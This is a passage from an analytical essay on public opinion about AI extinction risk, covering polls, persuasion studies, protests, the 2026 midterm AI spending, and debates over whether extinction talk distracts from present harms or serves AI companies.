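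In June Rethink Priorities (2023) asked another 2,407 adults for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26 percent, the median 15 percent and the most common about 1 percent, so a reporter could have written three quite different headlines. About 13 percent of respondents answered zero, whereas 66 percent in April had called extinction "not at all likely". The time limits in the two questions differ, but many people who choose that phrase probably mean a small chance rather than none.

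Answers to questions about worry depend just as much on wording. In YouGov's poll, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 72 percent answered a little or not at all. "Concerned" can mean that a person thinks extinction is likely, thinks it would be terrible, or feels anxious about it. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war.

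A pollster's description of AI may also have a large effect on people's answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9 percent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48 percent did. Its poll used a different description and offered more possible answers, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from Monmouth's phrase about thinking.

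Polls can get different results even when their wording is nearly the same. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities both asked, in almost the same words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Monmouth found 55 percent in favour and Rethink Priorities 70 percent. Monmouth had only 805 respondents. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and used a statistical model to make the results represent all adults, though a model can't do much to account for people who are never online.

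The same caution applies to three polls that quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement word for word. Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of adults agreed with it in June 2023. A month later, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a cautious approach to AI, found 70 percent agreement among voters. In 2024, only about 40 percent of the Harvard undergraduates who answered a student survey agreed.

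### What people want done

Questions about policy produce larger and steadier majorities than questions about extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Most polls also find a majority for slowing down, but its size depends on the alternatives offered.

Four of the polls in the table appear in news reports by Axios (*Exclusive poll*, 2023), Fox News, The Straits Times (*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*) and the Los Angeles Times, which describes an Associated Press-NORC poll. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another poll, from Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm that sells communications advice.

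| Poll | Commissioned by | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023; 1,001 voters | **Campaigners** | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News, December 2025; 1,001 voters | News outlet | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026; 1,277 adults | News agency | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
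| Quinnipiac, September 2026; adults | University | Four options for AI companies | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026; 1,000 voters | Public affairs firm | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| AP-NORC, October 2026; adults | News agency and research centre | Whether development is too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

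The campaigners' result is fairly close to the others, and YouGov did the interviews. A sponsor has more influence over which questions get asked than over the answers. In a second poll for the AI Policy Institute, YouGov asked 1,118 Americans in September 2023 whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63 percent of voters said it should. Few people had views on superintelligence at that time, so some respondents may have formed an opinion while reading the question.

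Voters agree much less about who should regulate AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Yet 74 percent in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, so a politician could satisfy much of the demand for government action with a law about jobs.

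### Before and after the summer

The break-ins and resignations of 2026 should have been a good test of whether events change opinion, and two polls found no clear shift. In September, 53 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 percent expected more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, a change that chance alone could produce in samples of that size. These questions were not about extinction, so people may have become more afraid of it without changing their answers. Sixty-nine percent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed reports that AI companies wanted a slowdown, but they may not have related the news to their own lives.

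Whether American opinion of AI has changed since 2023 depends on which earlier poll is used as the baseline. Opinion has turned sharply against AI if the baseline is Rethink Priorities' finding that 48 percent expected more good than harm, but has warmed if it is Monmouth's 9 percent. Fox News offers a more reliable comparison because it repeated its own question. The share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose 7 points to 63 percent between late 2023 and December 2025.

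### Outside the United States

A KPMG survey published in February 2023 found that 71 percent of people across 17 countries thought AI needed regulation. The share who were confident that their own government could regulate it ranged from 45 percent in Britain to 86 percent in China, with 49 percent in the United States and 70 percent in India, according to Axios. People in China may be less free to criticise their government to a pollster, so the survey may overstate their confidence.

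In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Seismic wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper by Trippenbach and colleagues. The survey's main finding was inconvenient for that aim, because respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

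An online poll of 1,800 Russian adults from 3 to 6 November 2026 asked whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports that over 60 percent called them justified, but its breakdown of 18 percent "definitely" and 41 percent "probably" adds up to 59 percent. Another 31 percent thought the fears were exaggerated. Russians over 60 were the most likely to find them justified, at 68 percent, compared with 49 percent of those under 30. In the United States, younger people are more worried than older people, at least about AI in general.

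None of these surveys asked how likely extinction was, so their results can't be compared with The Argument's 27 percent.

### Two tests of persuasion

Campaigners disagree over whether to talk about extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans recruited through online panels, to find which were most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

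Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, where it came fourth of six. The paper suggests that it scored low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

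The method only ranks messages against one another, so existential risk could come last even if all six themes moved people a lot. It also did not measure action, since nobody signed or wrote anything. Each theme had three messages, so a single clumsy one could lower the average, as happened with mental health. In the accompanying focus groups, people who cared about their jobs rarely connected this with politics because they thought it was up to them to retrain, so jobs may not mobilise people even though it was the winning theme.

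The other test measured belief before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk, followed by a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. The audience answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent among the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose from seven ranges, so it could only move in jumps. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

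The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed most, with nine going up and none going down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two went down and none went up.

The sample was about half of the roughly 180 people who had chosen to attend an evening event on human extinction, and Soares and Kestin wrote the study. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked a month later whether the change had lasted. Respondents were also told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. The result is still compatible with the message test, because an hour of argument may persuade an interested newcomer that the risk is higher, while one sentence about extinction does little to make a stranger sign a petition.

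### Petitions and protests

Signing a petition is the easiest way for people to take part. More than 100,000 people signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, which was open to anyone online, but no government has adopted the prohibition it called for. Appeals seem to have more effect when they reach a particular politician. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI asks supporters to write to their own member of parliament, and by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The government had not introduced a bill to create such rules by the end of that year.

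Few people protest about AI risk. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for an international halt to developing more powerful AI, and its demonstrations have mostly drawn dozens of people. In June 2025 its members gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused Google of breaking the promise it made in Seoul by releasing a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, before publishing a safety report. Google had already published the report by then, so the protest can't have prompted Google to publish it. But the protest helped turn a technical complaint into a political one. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same accusation.

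Members of another group, Stop AI, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's office in San Francisco and accepted arrest. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office for about a month, and others fasted for shorter periods outside Google DeepMind's. Neither company stopped developing AI. These protests are good evidence of how seriously a few people take the danger, but they can't show that many people agree.

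### Citizens chosen by lot

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot, which avoids the bias towards people who already care about the issue. Members also have time to hear evidence, so the result is closer to what the public would think if it had studied the question. The drawbacks are that organisers choose the experts and the question, and that governments can ignore the answer.

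In Britain, Connected by Data brought together 11 randomly selected people during the week of the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. They attended public events around the summit and asked for citizens to have a central role in governing AI. They did not take part in the summit itself, and 11 people are too few to represent a country. Belgium organised a larger panel while it held the presidency of the EU Council in early 2024. Sixty residents met over three weekends and sent recommendations on AI to European leaders. But negotiators had settled the terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel reported too late to affect them.

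AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added a principle on disability rights to the rules for its public models. The exercise changed a company decision, but only a small one, and Anthropic did not ask participants whether anyone should build a more powerful model.

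### Money in the midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave many more people a say on AI, though they were also voting on hundreds of other issues. Two networks of political groups spent heavily to influence AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation in place of state laws, while Public First wants stricter oversight. Most of the figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the donations come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

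| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half the money of its main fund |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
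| Contest over Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Meta had its own fund to oppose state regulation, as Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reports.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. But Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him, so spending alone can't explain his loss. The race also led OpenAI employees to object so strongly that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million he had planned to give.

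Little of the advertising tried to persuade anyone about AI. One of Leading the Future's first two candidate advertisements supported a Texas Republican and praised investment in American technology without mentioning AI directly. Both networks largely withdrew from direct support for candidates before the general election, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). An analysis by The Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. In one exception, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*).

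Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. On the other side, Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Their election will probably matter more than the totals, since both have experience drafting AI legislation.

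### What voters decided

In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 percent called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a major factor. Other outlets describe the same question as being about "AI and data centers", which leaves it unclear whether voters had AI itself in mind. The combined 56 percent is far higher than the 6 percent in The Argument's poll, mainly because it is easier to agree that an issue matters than to put it in one's top two. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked above data centres as crucial issues for voters.

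Voters changed decisions most directly through local ballots on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. They approved restrictions in 40 of 41 cases, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The outright ban that article lists in Ohio was a set of bans in 11 municipalities, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). More than 500 local jurisdictions had adopted bans or moratoriums before the election, after thousands of residents turned up to speak against data centres. Trackers count the ballot measures differently, and The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes that some were only advisory.

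Few of these votes were about extinction. When survey researchers asked 1,000 adults in August why they opposed data centres, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills, according to their article in The Conversation. Another 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its makers, which could mean many things. A ban in one town may also just send the project to another. Still, enough refusals, whatever the reasons, would make it slower and more expensive to build the computers that more powerful models need.

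Democrats won control of Congress, and several had campaigned against the AI industry. A national law on AI safety would still need 60 votes in the Senate. It would also need either the signature of a president who opposes slowing AI down or the votes of two thirds of both houses to override a veto.

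## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms or serves the companies

Some critics object to the extinction debate itself, arguing that it takes attention away from harms AI already causes, that it serves the companies, or that it is a panic that will produce bad laws. People often treat these charges as one, but each needs different evidence, and the charge that the debate serves the companies covers three different strategies.

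| Charge | Causal claim | What one would observe if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Attention is limited, so each story, grant or hearing about extinction leaves less for bias, privacy or jobs | Attention to present harms falls when attention to extinction rises, or grows less than it would have |
| Company strategy: advertising | A product that might end humanity sounds powerful, so warnings attract customers and investors | Sales or share prices rise because of the warnings |
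| Company strategy: deflection | Fear of future machines draws lawmakers away from existing products | Companies that warn also resist rules on present harms, and those rules get weaker |
| Company strategy: capture | Frightened lawmakers write rules that mainly hurt the companies' rivals | Companies that warn support such rules |
| Panic | Fear outruns the evidence, and lawmakers take shortcuts | Laws pass with little scrutiny, do more harm than good, and outlast the fear |

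### Less attention for present harms

In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. These include biased algorithms, invented facts, displaced artists, misinformation and loss of privacy. They cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses depending on a patient's race or gender. Nancy Jecker told the University of Washington that most people in the tech industry don't have to worry about a biased algorithm denying them a loan or parole. If those people lead the ethics debate, they may not notice what it leaves out. Jecker and colleagues don't dismiss extinction, but they want a "wide-angle lens" that also takes in AI's benefits and other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections.

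*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains how talk of extinction would displace attention to present harms. Like Hilgartner and Bosk, they start from the premise that attention is scarce, in this case among lawmakers, academics and funders. They add that people take cues from one another about what matters, so attention concentrates on the same issues. Rules designed for superintelligence may then suit present problems badly. Limits on releasing models openly, for example, could make AI systems harder to inspect and monopolies harder to prevent. One of the four authors is a vice president at Google. They think some research on extinction should continue, but that it shouldn't be a global priority.

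Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms, but not the other way round. Limited attention doesn't explain this difference, since a hearing on bias takes up time too. Their claim also requires that fixing present problems makes extinction less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) supports a similar claim, arguing that the social and political damage from today's AI could make other existential risks worse. But if so, people who fear extinction have their own reason to work on present harms, and the two groups compete less than the charge of distraction assumes.

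### The distraction argument, premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised several of the open letters. The reconstructed argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and its second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from these premises, so Swoboda and colleagues test the premises by asking whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

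- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry, and that extra money could pay for work on present harms too.
- **Executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation.** Executives are prominent, but so are academics and politicians. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing the risks down, so power and money explain the pattern better.
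- **Companies steer discussion towards future risks.** There is little evidence that they do so consistently. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically false images, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers complained of agreements that kept staff from alerting regulators to risks, which suggests a company that wanted less talk of danger.
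- **Politicians legislate for future AI.** California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

On premise 2, they reply that attention isn't always zero-sum, because concern about one AI risk can increase concern about others. They cite steady or growing search interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. They concede some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might put cleaning up training data first, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

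The replies to premise 1 work well against the suspicion that executives are directing the debate. But the argument in Noema depends only on attention being limited, not on any of the four effects. Swoboda and colleagues address limited attention under premise 2, where their evidence is weakest. Interest in AI ethics can keep growing and still grow more slowly than it would have without the extinction debate. Their legislative examples have the same problem, since California's legislature spent months on the catastrophe bill even though the governor vetoed it.

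### What headlines do to readers' concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

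The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

One exception came from the second experiment, where people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment, which was larger, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third result is compatible with a drop of up to 0.2 points, but not 0.42. So if headlines about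 extinction do distract individual readers, the effect is probably small.

Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about the same, which suggests that many didn't take the question literally. They also answered right after reading a few headlines, whereas the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is about years of coverage.

But the main limitation is that survey participants can rate one harm highly without rating another lower. They can give both bias and extinction a nine, but editors, foundations and legislative committees have to divide limited space, money and time. Newspapers could print less about bias and legislators could stop holding hearings on it even if readers worried about it as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, interprets the experiments in much the same way, as evidence against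 distraction of individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

Testing whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms would require comparing column space, grants and hearing time before and after a surge of interest in extinction, and estimating what would have happened otherwise. Nobody seems to have done this for the surge of September 2026. Up to late 2024, extinction and loss of control made up only about 7 percent of English-language news articles on AI harms, so they can't have crowded out much of the press coverage. Grants are harder to judge, because donors who fear extinction might never have paid for research on biased algorithms. The clearest displacement is inside effective altruism. Jecker and colleagues report that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of the movement, concedes that longtermism directs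 resources away from present concerns such as global poverty, which affects poor people in general more than victims of AI.

The best reply to the charge can grant that attention is limited. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price answers a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By his rough count, commercial aviation has one serious accident per ten million flights, and he thinks the acceptable risk for something that threatens the whole species should be lower still. Critics would therefore need to be extremely confident before setting the danger aside, and he doubts that the editors had the expertise for that. He would rather have one community work on both present harms and the risk of extinction.

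Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. His rule shows that a small probability isn't enough reason to ignore extinction, but not how much money or legislative time the subject deserves compared with bias or fraud. People who call extinction a distraction assume that it deserves less attention than it gets, so someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and someone who puts it at one in a million will disagree about whether a hearing on it was a distraction.

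### A strategy for the companies

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes the case that talk of extinction deflects attention from present harms. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. In December 1953, he writes, American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by pointing to a future danger so large that present harms look small, and suggesting that only they can control it. Lists of AI risks from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 didn't mention societal collapse. But in a September 2023 speech, the Commission's president repeated the one-sentence extinction statement and, moments later, praised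 American companies' voluntary rules.

Official language did change, but the rest of the timeline fits Kayser-Bril's argument less well. He writes that she pushed to water down the EU's AI Act a few months after the speech. But the version negotiators agreed on in December 2023 included duties for the most capable general models that were not in the Commission's original proposal. The Commission's main proposal to loosen the Act came in November 2025. It did postpone rules on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit, which can cause the kind of present harm he has in mind, but the Commission's reasons were competitiveness and late technical standards, not superintelligence.

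Kayser-Bril also cites the hyperloop, a proposed transport system that he says Elon Musk promoted in 2013 to stop California's high-speed railway. If so, Musk failed, because California began building the railway in 2015.

The comparison with tobacco companies, which denied the harms of their products, can support either side. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives found a cleverer method than denial. Swoboda and colleagues think that companies facing regulation normally minimise risks, and that exaggerating them would be a strange gamble because frightened voters and politicians may demand more regulation of every kind. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, a longtime defender of AI safety, calls such plots "incredibly dumb". He says researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In AI Impacts' latest survey, whose respondents were mostly academics,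 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander also says that executives gave the same warnings before they had companies. Sam Altman's warning about superhuman AI, which Senator Blumenthal read out in 2023, dates from February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch.

This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear, but they may still make use of it, since a sincere belief can also be good for business.

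Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of doom can work as advertising even if executives aren't lying. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* reports a common suspicion that the forecasts were meant to inflate the companies' value before they sold shares to the public, although Jacob Coxon denied that the warnings were marketing. Anthropic went public that autumn, at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion according to Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*. So the warnings didn't scare investors away, but growing sales alone could explain the price. OpenAI cited safety concerns as a reason to delay its own share sale, which would be unexpected if the warnings were advertising.

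It is easier to see how warnings can increase executives' authority, even if they don't increase sales. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that journalists assume the people who build AI must understand its dangers best. In it, the linguist Emily Bender complains that interviewers believe insiders whether they praise the technology or fear it, but put critics in a "sceptics box".

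### What the companies did about particular bills

A company that wants to deflect regulation can be expected to oppose strict laws, while one that wants to capture it can be expected to support laws that hurt its rivals. If a critic treats either response as proof of bad motives, neither could prove the critic wrong, so it matters which laws each company opposed or supported.

OpenAI best fits the charge that talk of extinction is a deflection. In 2022 it lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk under the AI Act, according to *Time*. It argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, so in private it was playing the danger down. Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that the governor later vetoed. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged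 at the federal level. By 2026 its president was a main donor to Leading the Future, the midterm political network that opposes state AI laws. This record is good evidence that signing a warning didn't commit OpenAI to supporting the laws that followed from it, but poor evidence that the warning was a lobbying tool, since OpenAI played down the danger and opposed strict rules when it lobbied.

The charge of regulatory capture fits Anthropic better. The company told California's governor that the benefits of SB 1047, after amendments, probably outweighed the costs, and it endorsed SB 53 the next year. It has also funded candidates who want stricter oversight. In 2026 it drafted a federal bill which, according to Zeteo, would let regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Zeteo reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people,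 but thresholds like these usually determine which dangers trigger special rules and don't make smaller harms legal. Wilcox points to Anthropic's campaign for limits on exports of advanced chips to China and its suspicion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both positions would hurt its competitors.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 and export controls is also what one would expect from a company that believes what it says. SB 53 weighs most on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and spares start-ups, so it would be a poor way to keep newcomers out. But a company that already publishes safety frameworks can comply more cheaply than a large rival that doesn't. Export controls are harder to interpret, because a company could support them for either national security or commercial advantage. Anthropic's position on a rule that reduced catastrophic risk but cost it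 more than its competitors would be better evidence of its motives.

Some of the companies' harshest critics fear extinction themselves. In the week Anthropic's shares began trading, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the leaders of ControlAI signed a "MisAnthropic Statement". Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile account, reports that they accused Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. Hendrycks's organisation had collected the executives' signatures in 2023. People who want to stop Anthropic's work are unlikely to be promoting its products, so this counts strongly against the idea that the extinction argument belongs to the industry. It also means that people can believe a company is profiting from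 the danger without thinking the danger is imaginary.

AlgorithmWatch published Kayser-Bril's attack, but it says in its position paper that it takes long-term risks seriously. It objects to giving superintelligence outsized attention while existing models already need regulation.

### A panic that invites harmful rules

The last charge is that fear will lead to harmful laws. An article in New Humanist raises this as a concern for democracy, arguing that frightened governments adopt emergency powers and keep the restrictions after the fear has passed. The investor Peter Thiel was among the first to warn that fear-driven rules for AI could do more harm than good. He has money in AI companies, so anyone who discounts warnings of extinction because executives profit from them should discount his warning too.

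Some proposals are drastic enough to justify the concern. Dossier objects to a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would gather AI chips into declared facilities, monitor how people use them and restrict some research. The treaty would give governments power over what scientists may study. Its supporters think nothing weaker would work, because a single unmonitored project could kill everyone. Whether that power is justified therefore depends on how large the risk is, and calling the fear a panic doesn't settle that question.

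Lawmakers don't seem to have legislated in a panic so far. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and the White House accord is voluntary. The public hasn't panicked either. The share of Britons who ranked AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7 to 17 percent between 2022 and 2023, according to YouGov figures in New Humanist, but protests have stayed small and few voters treat AI as a top issue. Part of the press may have panicked in September 2026. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) thinks the press's obsession with doomsday hid a deadlier problem, which is that American regulators no longer protect the public. If he is right, the danger in the United States is too little regulation.

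People who don't fear extinction can also raise exaggerated alarm about AI. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* argues that the field of AI ethics treats too many developments as urgent moral problems.

But harsh laws could still follow a frightening event, even though none have passed so far. The Restricted Data category, which Congress created during the spy scare of 1946, still exists. The rules on recombinant DNA did loosen, but they came from a research agency that could revise them without a new act of Congress.

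New Humanist argues that, whether or not the fear is justified, new laws on AI should be carefully built, publicly debated, open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. The British and American testing institutes do poorly on some of these tests, because neither began with legislation and critics say they haven't explained why they focus on some risks and not others. The EU's AI Act does better, since elected representatives voted for it and it concentrates on high-risk uses. It requires periodic reviews but has no expiry date that would force legislators to decide again.
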